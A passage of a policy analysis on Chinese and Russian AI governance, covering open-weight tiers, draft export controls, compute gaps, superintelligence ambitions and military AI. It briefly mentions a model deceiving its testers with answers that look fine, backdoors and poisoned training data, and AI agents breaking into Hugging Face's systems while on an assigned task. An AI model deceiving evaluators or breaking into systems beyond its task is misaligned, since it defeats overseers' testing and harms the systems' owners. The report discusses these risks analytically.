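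Lee relies heavily on Chen's essay, though, and calls it the clearest evidence. Chen is a security minister, and would put political security first whatever his colleagues thought. The day after his essay appeared, a committee supervised by the CAC, which is on the same side of Lee's table as Chen, published a framework that mentions recursive self-improvement in its preface and lists innovation as its first priority. Control and safety also overlap because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's.

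American negotiators could therefore find partners among the control agencies for work on runaway systems. They would have a harder time finding partners for pacing, because nobody in Lee's table is asking for it. Public pressure is unlikely to change that soon. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) argues that the debate is quiet because the state controls it, not because people consent. The silence is therefore poor evidence that the public agrees with the government's pace.

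### Tiers for open models

For several years Beijing encouraged developers to publish their models' weights, for security as well as economic reasons. Ministries, banks and the army can run a model offline on secret data if they have its weights, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Companies had their own motives. Cheung and Wang report that a product director at Zhipu said openness made a company famous and that American customers would not trust a closed Chinese service. Secrecy doesn't always come from the state either. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to one of its strongest Qwen models without releasing it.

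In May 2026 a court within China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open models, where the law professor Chen Bing proposed three tiers:

- Developers would register basic, general-purpose technology with the government and release it.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Technology central to national security would stay closed, or open only within strict limits.

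Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing the weights of any model that could help make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws. Many Western safety researchers want something similar. Two law scholars at Tongji University would instead tie controls to how capable a model is and how far it could spread, and would create a permanent center to assess open models. They don't think open models urgently need regulating yet, but say this could change quickly if capabilities increase sharply.

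The Commerce Ministry held its own discussions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, closed-door talks on limiting foreign access to the most advanced models began in June and also involved the state planning agency. Officials considered treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offenses under the National Security Law. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining tiered control to the public.

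A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights changes little. He said that few people have the computing power to threaten China with such large models, and that the United States, which has it, already has better models. This is a fair answer to worries about a rival state, but it is much less convincing about criminals, who could rent enough computers for one serious attack.

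### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, and agents that serve defense, core government work or key infrastructure. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also lists large computing clusters among the targets. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious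 code and restrict exports of technology for finding security flaws.

The draft's exemptions are broad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open releases or academic papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Concordia AI summed up the draft as "not the end of open weight". Exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately, and the public comment period closed on 15 November.

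China's Commerce Ministry gave misuse as one reason for the proposed revision of export controls, citing AI systems that could write and modify malicious software on their own and threaten critical infrastructure. It also called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Analysts quoted in Global Times spoke of keeping core technology from leaving the country.

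The draft's design mostly fits a government that wants to keep its technology. Such a government would restrict transfers of models and chip designs but let foreigners go on paying for access. A government chiefly worried about catastrophic misuse would care what foreigners could do with a model, whether they downloaded it or used it online. It would also worry about misuse at home, which an export rule doesn't address. The ban on malicious-code technology does fit a concern about misuse, while the ban on models trained on state data is plainly meant to protect secrets.

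The draft is therefore probably meant mainly to protect secrets and profits, and to a lesser extent to prevent cyberattacks. Nothing in it would slow the development of a Chinese model. It could still matter to safety, because it would give officials a legal way to examine some powerful models before their developers send them abroad. Licensing officers could one day ask about weapons knowledge as well as trade secrets.

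### Does censorship help or get in the way?

Some observers think China's control over chatbots shows that it could control more dangerous systems. The state already makes companies test models before launch, file the results and change products that fail. It can also act quickly and with little argument. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes Beijing's likely response to a rogue AI as shutting down the system, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible.

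That confidence rests on legal and police power, which China has. But managing frontier risk also takes technical skill, and enforcing content rules does little to build it. An official can read an answer about Xinjiang and see at once whether it breaks the rules, but a model that deceives its testers gives answers that look fine. The state can shut down such a system only if somebody notices the problem while the system is still on computers the state can reach.

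Officials know about part of this gap. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical center under the CAC, said in September that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another expert described a planned system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. Chinese standards already let developers hire outside assessors, but Beijing has not proposed placing evaluators inside companies, which Amodei wants.

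Lee argues the opposite, that censorship draws attention away from safety. On this account, Chinese developers worry most about violations involving political content, because these can lose them future business, and distant catastrophes are hard to prioritize when the company's survival is already at risk. CAICT's own report supports this, finding that foreign tests emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests emphasize compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

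Official attention to frontier risk has grown with each version of the framework even as content rules multiplied, so those rules cannot simply be crowding it out. Crowding out is more plausible inside companies, where the same few safety specialists must prepare thousands of political questions and refresh them every month. Nobody has published figures on how Chinese developers divide that work, so the size of the effect is unknown.

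A simpler explanation is that Beijing regulates frontier risk lightly because it wants growth. Zhang (2024), a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argued that China's AI rules gave the public little protection and signaled that industry could go ahead. Zhang warned that this leniency could let regulation fall behind until accidents or even disasters followed. The draft export controls and companion rules are stricter than those Zhang described, but developers are still free to train whatever they like.

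What would change Chinese practice depends on which explanation is right. If the obstacle is a lack of skill, better tests would help, including foreign ones. If it is companies' limited attention, the CAC could make a test for weapons knowledge or deception a condition of filing, and developers would have to find the staff, as they did for political content. If it is the desire for growth, Beijing will probably adopt such a test only when it would do little to slow growth, or after an accident makes the danger hard to ignore.

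## Whether Beijing is racing to build superintelligence

A government that puts growth first might still race to build superintelligence if it expected superintelligence to produce the growth. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, whereas AGI would only match them. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, sums up the American view as a belief that the first nation to reach superintelligence "wins everything". Whether Beijing believes this too is less clear, because "race" can refer to three contests:

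- Capability: who builds the most capable model. Superintelligence lies at the far end of this race.
- Use: who puts AI to work in the most factories, hospitals and offices.
- Military advantage: whose armed forces gain more from AI.

A pause in training frontier models would stop the capability race among the developers who joined it, but the contest to adopt AI could continue for years as factories kept installing existing models.

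The Chinese state works hardest at spreading the use of AI. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with some state help, but there is no known state program behind them.

### Putting AI to work

In August 2025 the State Council published its guideline for the AI+ Initiative. It sets targets for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). American accounts often exaggerate these targets. VandeHei, for example, describes a plan to integrate AI across 90 percent of the economy. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts as a smart device, China could reach the targets without changing most workplaces much.

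In December 2026 Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that AI's penetration rate in key industries had passed 80 percent. The plan uses a different measure, so this figure doesn't prove that it is ahead of schedule. The projects officials chose are more informative. The state planning agency wants to prioritize mining, work at heights and disaster response, and China has set up more than 30 pilot bases where companies can try AI at lower cost.

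Local officials have similar incentives. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that superiors judge these officials on jobs, the tax base, innovation and social stability. A mayor gains more from a robot factory that hires people than from a laboratory that might build superintelligence somewhere else.

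Spending also suggests that Beijing is focused more on using AI than on winning a capability race. In 2025 America's four biggest technology companies put at least $350 billion into AI, while their Chinese equivalents put in less than $40 billion, as Cheung and Wang report. For 2026 the American companies announced $650 billion, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government determined to win the capability race could have tried to close some of that gap. Yet DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in May 2026, raised only about $7.4 billion, roughly 1 percent of that $650 billion. A state AI fund took part, but founder Liang Wenfeng put in about 40 percent. "The government won't give me a single cent," he told investors, according to an unconfirmed transcript, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. He presumably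 meant subsidies, since the state fund was buying a share of the company.

Beijing has given chipmakers more support, but its reasons are harder to interpret. A domestic chip industry would help China train frontier models, but it would also supply factories and protect the economy from sanctions. Yet after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought it would be decisive, would probably have bought every good chip it could.

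However, a lack of state spending doesn't prove that China isn't racing. The American capability race also runs mostly on private money, and Washington has no known state project to build superintelligence either. Chinese companies could race in the same way, without instructions from Beijing.

### AGI in the plan and in the companies

VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026, about five times as many as in the previous plan. The plan includes a call to "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, a much more modest aim. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks "AGI" is now the better translation because the plan mentions general-purpose models separately. But a participant in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part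 of 5 year plan*, pointed out that the call fills less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite, partly on the basis of a speech Xi gave about seven years before DeepSeek's R1 appeared. It argues that the speech presupposed AGI ambitions, even though Xi never used the term. By that standard, almost any speech in favor of leading the world in AI would count as evidence of AGI ambitions. Better evidence comes from April 2025, when Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed a Politburo study session led by Xi. China's leaders have therefore heard from someone who takes AGI seriously, though he may not have persuaded them. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced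 that AGI will soon change everything.

Some Chinese companies are seriously interested in using AI to develop better AI. Liang told investors that DeepSeek's models should first be useful to DeepSeek, because a model that speeds up the company's research is the fastest route to AGI. In November 2026, Tang Jie of Z.ai called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's AI model, told officials and investors in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

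Other developers have worked on self-improvement without using the term. MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, announced a system that found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Qian points out that the institute described this work in the language of the AI+ Initiative. A program described as part of the race for wider use can therefore contribute to the capability race too.

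New models are also arriving quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after Kimi K3, and DeepSeek went from R1 in January 2025 to V4 Pro by May 2026. This shows that Chinese developers compete hard to make better models, but they would do that for customers and fame even if nobody in China wanted superintelligence.

When Chinese developers say AGI, they often mean something more limited than Americans do. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Many leading Chinese scientists also think AGI will need a body and will have to learn by acting in the world, which they expect to take much longer than having software rewrite software. jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

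That distinction may not last. AI research is human work, so an AI that could do all human work could also design its successor. Liang expects AI to go beyond existing human knowledge and sees no limit yet to what larger language models can do. A company could set out to automate office work and end up with something much more capable.

### The computing gap

Chinese founders tend to think they are further behind than test scores suggest. The best public Chinese models trail American ones by roughly three to eight months. But DeepSeek puts its own lag at 12 to 18 months, according to minutes of Liang's May meeting that Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Cheung and Wang, working from a leaked text of the same talk, give the figure as two years.

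Speakers at the January 2026 AGI conference put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20 percent, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. One suggested even this might be "highly optimistic".

Computing power explains most of the pessimism. The minutes include these figures:

- DeepSeek uses about one-twentieth of the computing power of leading American companies.
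- It has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which arrived in the two months before the report. Some American companies have clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.
- The largest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, against tens of billions in China's most advanced models. (A model's total can be far higher, because many models switch on only some of their parameters for each word.)
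- DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the American ones even if it spent all its new funding on computing.

Chinese chips are not yet a full substitute for Nvidia's. Liang said it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, according to Cheung and Wang. People in the industry told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind, and that Chinese companies still trained their frontier models largely on Nvidia hardware in other countries.

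Liang was asking for money, so he had a reason to blame a lack of resources. The founders may still be right, because test scores compare only public models and are little evidence of who has the resources to build the next one. If the founders are right, Chinese developers would have more trouble pulling ahead during an American pause than the gap of a few months suggests.

The chip shortage could either improve or worsen safety. It could worsen it because developers may cut back on testing to save chips for training. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues this, and added that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power. But they would want the chips regardless of safety, and a company with more chips might not use them for testing.

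The chip shortage could also make a slowdown attractive to Chinese developers. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and self-improvement doubles their pace while Chinese developers, with fewer chips, continue as before. In a year the Americans would make two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the Chinese would make one, so the lead would grow from 6 months to 18. A joint limit on self-improvement would prevent this. Liang expects AI research to accelerate as AI takes over more of it, so such a limit might help DeepSeek more than it hurt. He is not known to have asked for one, perhaps because he hopes to narrow the gap to three to six months without it, or because he doubts that Americans would comply.

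Whether a Chinese developer would benefit from a slowdown therefore depends on the terms. It would gain most if only the Americans slowed down, and might gain from a joint limit that left room to catch up. A freeze that kept every company at its current level would leave the Chinese developer permanently behind.

### What the Chinese military wants

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernization in three overlapping stages. Mechanization gave it tanks, ships and aircraft, and "informatization" links them through sensors and networks. "Intelligentization" (*zhinenghua*) means using AI throughout the force to find targets, steer unmanned vehicles, plan operations and help commanders decide faster than the enemy. China's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. According to Anthropic, PLA strategists see intelligentization as a way to catch up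 with the American military and eventually surpass it.

That goal gives the PLA a reason to move quickly, while China's public calls for restraint come mostly from its diplomats. At United Nations talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, so a drone with a working off switch would remain legal. In 2021 China urged countries to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Its leaders have since spoken about human control of nuclear and military decisions.

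Chinese commanders have their own reason to worry about control, since the PLA answers to the Party and neither wants weapons that act against orders. This could interest them in reliable systems and in rules for avoiding accidents, but it gives them no reason to accept weaker AI than their rivals have.

Much of what the PLA wants doesn't require a frontier model. A drone needs a small, fast model that works without a connection to a data center. Recognizing vehicles in satellite images, scheduling repairs and translating intercepted messages also take far less than the best available AI. Anthropic reports that the PLA bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, at a time when DeepSeek was well behind the frontier. China's greatest strength in drones may be its factories, since the Chinese company DJI alone has more than 70 percent of the world market.

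Hacking is an important exception. Kimi K3 fell far short of the best American models in the July 2026 tests on browser flaws, so a military hacking unit would have good reason to want the best model available. Frontier models might also help plan a complex campaign, although generals would have to trust the advice.

A pause on frontier training would leave most military AI untouched. That might make a pause easier for the PLA to accept, though not for its hacking units. But Washington could not count on a pause to end the military competition, and would need separate agreements on weapons.

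### What each answer would mean for policy

If Beijing were secretly racing to build superintelligence, an American pause without an agreement would be very risky. Washington would need tight chip controls, or an agreement with inspections strict enough to find a hidden project. Deterrence by threat of sabotage would also make more sense, because a government that expected superintelligence to be decisive would fear an American attempt to build it.

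If China mainly wanted to spread AI through its economy, Beijing would lose little by accepting a limit on the most extreme training, provided that ordinary models stayed legal. The United States would then have more to fear from falling behind in robots, cheap models and foreign sales than in superintelligence, and building superintelligence faster would be a poor way to address that.

The evidence best fits a mixture in which Beijing promotes the use of AI and keeps AGI open as an option, while some companies pursue AGI for their own reasons. In that case, Speaker Johnson is probably right that Chinese developers would carry on if the United States stopped alone, because nobody would be telling them to stop. But Beijing could restrain them as part of an agreement without abandoning a national project. The policy question is then what would persuade it to do so. A limit only on AI self-improvement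 would threaten its plans for growth less than a general limit on computing power.

Beijing's position could also change quickly, especially if its leaders decided that the United States was about to win something decisive. Several events would be signs of a state drive for superintelligence:

- The government sends most of the best domestic chips to one training project. Graylin and colleagues expect the first of Huawei's new 8,192-chip systems to go mainly to Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators, state-owned firms and laboratories.
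- Beijing drops its limits on Nvidia imports and buys as many advanced chips as it can for a few laboratories.
- Officials order healthy competitors to hand over researchers and computers to a single institute. Ordinary mergers would prove little, since Liang already expects the market to shrink to three or four serious developers.
- A national plan gives AGI a deadline, a budget and an agency in charge.
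- Large numbers of chips disappear from known data centers while leading researchers stop publishing.

A decision to stop releasing open weights would be more ambiguous. A company might do it to earn more money, and Beijing might require it so that hacking tools or trade secrets don't leave China. The decision would point to a secret race only if the same developers were also getting far more chips than their public products needed.

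## Russia: developers, rules and attitudes to risk

Russia could not join a race to superintelligence soon even if its leaders wanted to, because it doesn't have the chips. Russian officials worry much more about depending on foreign technology than about losing control of AI, and the country's AI rules reflect that. Russia still matters to Western policy because its army and hackers can do harm with AI well behind the frontier.

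### Russian models and their Chinese foundations

Sber trains its largest models itself, including GigaChat 3 Ultra, whose design closely follows DeepSeek's V3. The model has 702 billion parameters and uses about 36 billion of them at a time. Sber published its weights in November 2025. Yandex trained its small YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch, but for the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro it started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and trained them further.

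Andrei Kostin, the head of the state bank VTB, told a banking congress in May 2026 that Russia lagged far behind the United States and China. "Whatever we do, we still have Chinese letters appear," he said, according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026). Stray Chinese characters in a model's Russian output often mean that it was built on a Chinese model.

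Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chairman and chair of the AI Alliance's supervisory board, describes the industry differently. In July he said that members of the Alliance, an association of large Russian companies, had built their language models from the beginning as a "sovereign stack, independent of external suppliers", according to the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026). His examples of a mature Russian industry included T-Bank's open models T-Lite and T-Pro, but T-Bank built both on Qwen. His description fits Sber much better than it fits the other members.

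When asked whether China might limit access to its best models, Vedyakhin said he expected access to become more regulated but did not think Russia would lose it completely. The export controls Beijing drafted in October would exempt weights already public, so Russian companies could keep using the models they have. They would be worse off if Chinese developers stopped publishing new ones.

Russian developers are severely short of computing power. The United States restricted chip exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Nvidia left the country that year. Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer, the fastest in Russia when it started work in 2021, has about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 newer chips and still complains of having too few. Russian companies may have gained access to many more chips since 2021 through smuggling or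 by renting computers abroad, but they have little reason to publish the numbers.

President Vladimir Putin seems to have doubts about trying to catch up at the frontier. At Sber's annual AI conference on 26 November 2026, he said that the most advanced models kept getting more expensive and might never pay off, which was a risk for the banks that lend to such projects. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) also quotes him as saying that having the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority. He still wants more data centers, and large and small nuclear power plants to run them.

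Some of the people who could have built those data centers have left. Kiselev points to Nebius, a Netherlands-based company set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, which agreed in 2025 to supply Microsoft with AI computing power in a deal worth billions of dollars. Kiselev argues that no company inside Russia could have won that contract, because of sanctions and because foreign customers don't want Russian state agencies to see their data. Even so, Gateway House's *The Kremlin* (2026) counted 38 Russian AI companies in August and noted that the state still funds startups.

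### What Russian leaders say about AI risk

In November 2025 Vedyakhin told Reuters that a new "nuclear club" was forming, and that a country either had its own national language model or it didn't. He was making a point about independence rather than warning that AI could be a weapon of mass destruction. He wanted Russian models for areas such as health care, education and public services, where it would be unsafe to give confidential data to a foreign system.

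The comparison may still help predict how Russia would respond to limits on AI. The countries that had nuclear weapons by 1967 wrote a treaty that closed the nuclear club to everyone else. An executive who sees AI as a similar club might suspect that a proposed limit on large models was meant to keep Russia out.

At a July 2026 conference in Shanghai, Vedyakhin said that the Alliance favored "controlled autonomy", in which AI agents would enter critical infrastructure only after building a record of reliability on routine tasks. He added that current models can't set their own goals, so Russia's task was to build practical AI rather than race for AGI, according to the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026).

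Gradual deployment is a sensible precaution against ordinary errors, but a model may be dangerous even if it doesn't set its own goals. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had started from an assigned task.

Sber has also been giving its agents a lot of freedom. At the end of 2025 it made its first corporate loan with no employee involved from application to decision. Its stand in Shanghai showed a "self-developing" agent that visitors could watch changing.

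Elvira Nabiullina, the governor of Russia's central bank, told the May banking congress that the main current risk in AI was overregulation. She said that if Russia starts restricting AI in detail because of risks that not everyone understands, "everything will just come to a standstill here". She supported a law that defined basic terms and encouraged Russian models. Kostin wanted the most liberal legislation possible, and the head of Alfa Bank said that regulating AI was unnecessary and, at this stage, impossible.

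Nabiullina was speaking to bankers about a technology that banks use to assess loans and detect fraud. Her remark shows what she thinks of detailed rules for Russian companies, but it is almost no evidence of whether she believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It also doesn't represent the whole industry. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (2025), by Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, who all work for Sber, reports that the share of Russian AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35 to 22 percent between surveys in 2021 and 2023.

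Putin has spoken about AI for almost a decade, and dependence on foreigners is his most constant theme:

- In September 2017 he told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came to lead.
- In November 2023 he warned against a Western monopoly in AI and promised a more ambitious Russian strategy, as GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West’s “AI monopoly”* reported.
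- In October 2025 he said that information technologies, including AI, carried "rather serious risks". The remark came in a greeting to a conference on human rights and concerned citizens' digital rights, according to Interfax's *AI development unlocks new opportunities for economic growth, while bearing serious risks* (2025).
- In April 2026 he called for Russian AI products to be as sovereign as possible, at a Kremlin meeting that linked AI to national defense. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that he wanted Russia to develop and train foundation models without relying on foreign software libraries.

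Putin's November 2026 speech came closer to Western worries. He said that AI incidents had multiplied around the world, and that specialists were calling October "black October" because of a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Vesti's *Путин: наблюдается рост инцидентов с использованием ИИ* (2026) reported him as saying that AI could greatly magnify human mistakes and malice, and that its access to data, systems and resources could create further threats. RBC's *Путин напомнил о «черном октябре», говоря о регулировании ИИ* (2026) reported that he also called for human control over the actions of AI agents.

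This is evidence that Putin takes misuse seriously. His call for human control of AI agents could also cover loss of control, but he seems to have meant agents that make mistakes or fall into the wrong hands. He proposed better protection for the state, infrastructure, businesses and citizens. In the same speech he opposed "excessive prohibitions" and said that trying to block technologies could not work.

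Putin spoke at least as forcefully about the risk from foreigners. He said Russia must never be in a position where somebody abroad "presses a button" and everything stops working, or secretly uses a program for their own purposes. According to Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026), he mentioned foreign partners who had left and put Russian companies in a difficult position. Many Western suppliers did leave after the invasion, so this fear comes from experience. He also warned that a model trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of people.

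Putin said that Russia must itself determine the requirements for the "safety, quality and behavior" of its foundation models. This matters particularly for diplomacy because a leader who says this could still agree to a shared limit, but would probably resist safety standards written by American companies or institutes.

### Little visible work on loss of control

No Russian company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and none appears in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Neither Sber nor Yandex is known to have published a frontier safety framework, or tests of whether its models can deceive people, copy themselves or help build weapons. Their models may be too weak for some of these tests to find much, but the companies can't know that without testing. Russian companies can also build on stronger Chinese models.

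Alexey Turchin, a Russian who writes about threats to human survival, published a classification of AI catastrophes with the American researcher David Denkenberger, including several in which AI escapes human control. Researchers at T-Bank's technology company and at AIRI, an AI institute in Moscow, have published work on interpretability, which could one day help people detect deception by a model. But researchers also study interpretability to make models more useful, so these papers don't show that either organisation fears losing control of AI.

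Russia's AI ethics code, which Sber, Yandex and other companies signed in October 2021, has a clause on "recursive self-improvement". It encourages signatories to work together to study how "strong" AI might emerge and to prevent its potential threats, and it says the state should control the use of such AI. The danger was therefore known in Russia a year before ChatGPT appeared. But the clause contains no test or limit, and companies may ignore it without penalty.

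Much less is publicly known about Russian developers than about Chinese ones. No organization follows Russian safety research the way Concordia AI follows China's. Most of what outsiders know comes from state media, company announcements and legal commentary, some of it by Sber's own lawyers. There is no leaked strategy talk like Liang Wenfeng's, and no detailed foreign test of a Russian model like CAISI's tests of DeepSeek. With so little evidence, outsiders can't tell whether Russian developers are seriously concerned about safety or completely indifferent to it.

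### What the rules are for

Russia has several sets of AI rules, most of them voluntary. They deal mainly with dangers that have little to do with catastrophe.

| Rule | Legal force | Main dangers it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics code, 2021 | Voluntary | Careless or unfair use; one clause on self-improving AI |
| Standards and certification for "trusted" AI | Mostly voluntary | Systems that are unreliable or easy to attack |
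| Central bank recommendations, June 2026 | Advisory | Cyberattacks, wrongful payments, weak suppliers |
| AI law, July 2026 | Binding | Dependence on foreign technology, foreign values in models |
| Broader AI bill, March 2026 | Not in force | Unsafe use of AI in various fields |

Russia added "trusted AI" to its national AI strategy in a 2024 revision. The strategy defines it as technology that meets safety standards, treats people fairly, and does not harm them or damage the interests of society and the state. Because it includes the state's interests, this definition is broader than most Western definitions of trustworthy AI, and officials could use it to call an AI system untrustworthy for giving unwelcome political answers.

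In practice, much of the work is technical. A state program for 2021 to 2024 planned 131 AI standards in fields such as health care, transport and construction. According to Neznamov and colleagues, a voluntary certification system called Intellimetrics is meant to check that an AI product performs as advertised where customers will use it. The Institute for System Programming in Moscow looks for flaws in widely used AI software and studies attacks on models. This work helps keep a medical scanner from failing or an attacker from corrupting it, but it doesn't show whether a much more capable system would follow instructions when unmonitored.

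The central bank's recommendations are more concrete. The bank describes how attackers might target AI systems and advises financial institutions to write their own threat models and make a deputy head for information security responsible for them. The Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026) says an employee should confirm the operation where AI is part of a critical process with high security risks, particularly payments. The bank also says that a supplier's model deserves more trust if the supplier pays outsiders to find flaws in it.

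The Bank of Russia published this document three weeks after Nabiullina's remark about overregulation. The document is consistent with her remark, since its recommendations are not binding and deal with dangers that banks already understand. The Bank of Russia's *AI in finance* (2026) reported that in May the bank also proposed platforms where financial institutions could share data to train AI against fraud. Sber's automatic corporate loan doesn't clearly go against the advice on human confirmation, which came after the loan and singled out payments.

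In March 2026 the Digital Development Ministry published a general AI bill with rules and duties for companies in the AI market. In June the government prepared a new text that moved from strict regulation to stimulating the industry, according to RT's *В России подготовили новую версию законопроекта об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). CNews' *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026) reported that the new text also dropped the idea of banning foreign models or forcing all businesses to switch to Russian ones. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a law on 8 July. Putin signed it later that month, and most of it took effect on 1 September.

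The law covers "large fundamental models", meaning general-purpose models that perform many intellectual tasks about as well as people and have at least 1 billion parameters, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). That parameter threshold is very low, since a model that size can run on a phone and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3,000 times as many parameters. The threshold separates general-purpose models from simpler software, but it can't be used to identify the dangerous ones.

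State support goes to two categories of model. Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes them as follows:

- A "sovereign" model comes from a developer under Russian control that can repeat the whole process of building it, including the training, with its own resources. The data must stay in Russian-owned data centers in Russia.
- A "national" model must meet similar conditions on ownership and data, but its developer may use foreign components with an open license. This would allow a Russian company to build on Qwen.

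Sovereign and national models must both pass a check for conformity with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure that the government has to write. This check is the nearest Russian equivalent of Chinese content security. The government can also reserve certain tasks for these models, for example in state information systems.

Developers of these models must take organizational and technical measures to keep them safe, write rules for operating, updating and retiring them, and keep documents that let others judge whether they are safe to use. The last duty could be useful for frontier safety if officials asked for evidence about dangerous capabilities. But Firm.One lists no duty to test for such capabilities or to hold back a dangerous model. Its account also suggests that the duties don't apply to a developer that never seeks sovereign or national status.

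The law may become stricter. Vyacheslav Volodin, the Duma's speaker, called it a framework and said deputies must return to its main provisions before the end of the year, according to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). In July Firm.One listed the March bill and many detailed regulations as still in preparation.

### Military AI

The AI bill that deputies approved at first reading left defense and state security to other laws and presidential acts, according to the Moskva News Agency's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). Civilian rules therefore cover little of what the army may do.

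In Ukraine, both sides use AI to help drones navigate and find targets. A major reason is jamming, which can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that recognizes a vehicle with its own camera can finish the attack without the pilot.

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The drone compares what its camera sees with stored images of the terrain, so it depends less on satellite navigation. Its computer combined a Chinese circuit board with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small and fairly cheap device made for robots. Ukraine has reason to stress the danger, but it could examine wrecked drones, so its account of the parts is fairly reliable. It is much harder to check how often the V2U attacks without a human decision.

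The V2U shows why Russia's weakness in large models doesn't keep it from fielding autonomous weapons. A drone needs only one small module, which is much easier to smuggle than a rack of data center chips. Russia can also test and improve such weapons every week in the war it is fighting. On the battlefield, it could be ahead of countries with far better AI laboratories.

At the United Nations, Russia has consistently opposed even early steps toward binding rules on autonomous weapons, including two General Assembly resolutions that did not ban anything. On 22 December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General to collect countries' views and write a report (resolution 78/241). Russia voted against it along with Belarus, India and Mali, while China abstained. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to set up informal consultations (resolution 79/62),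 and only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in opposing it.

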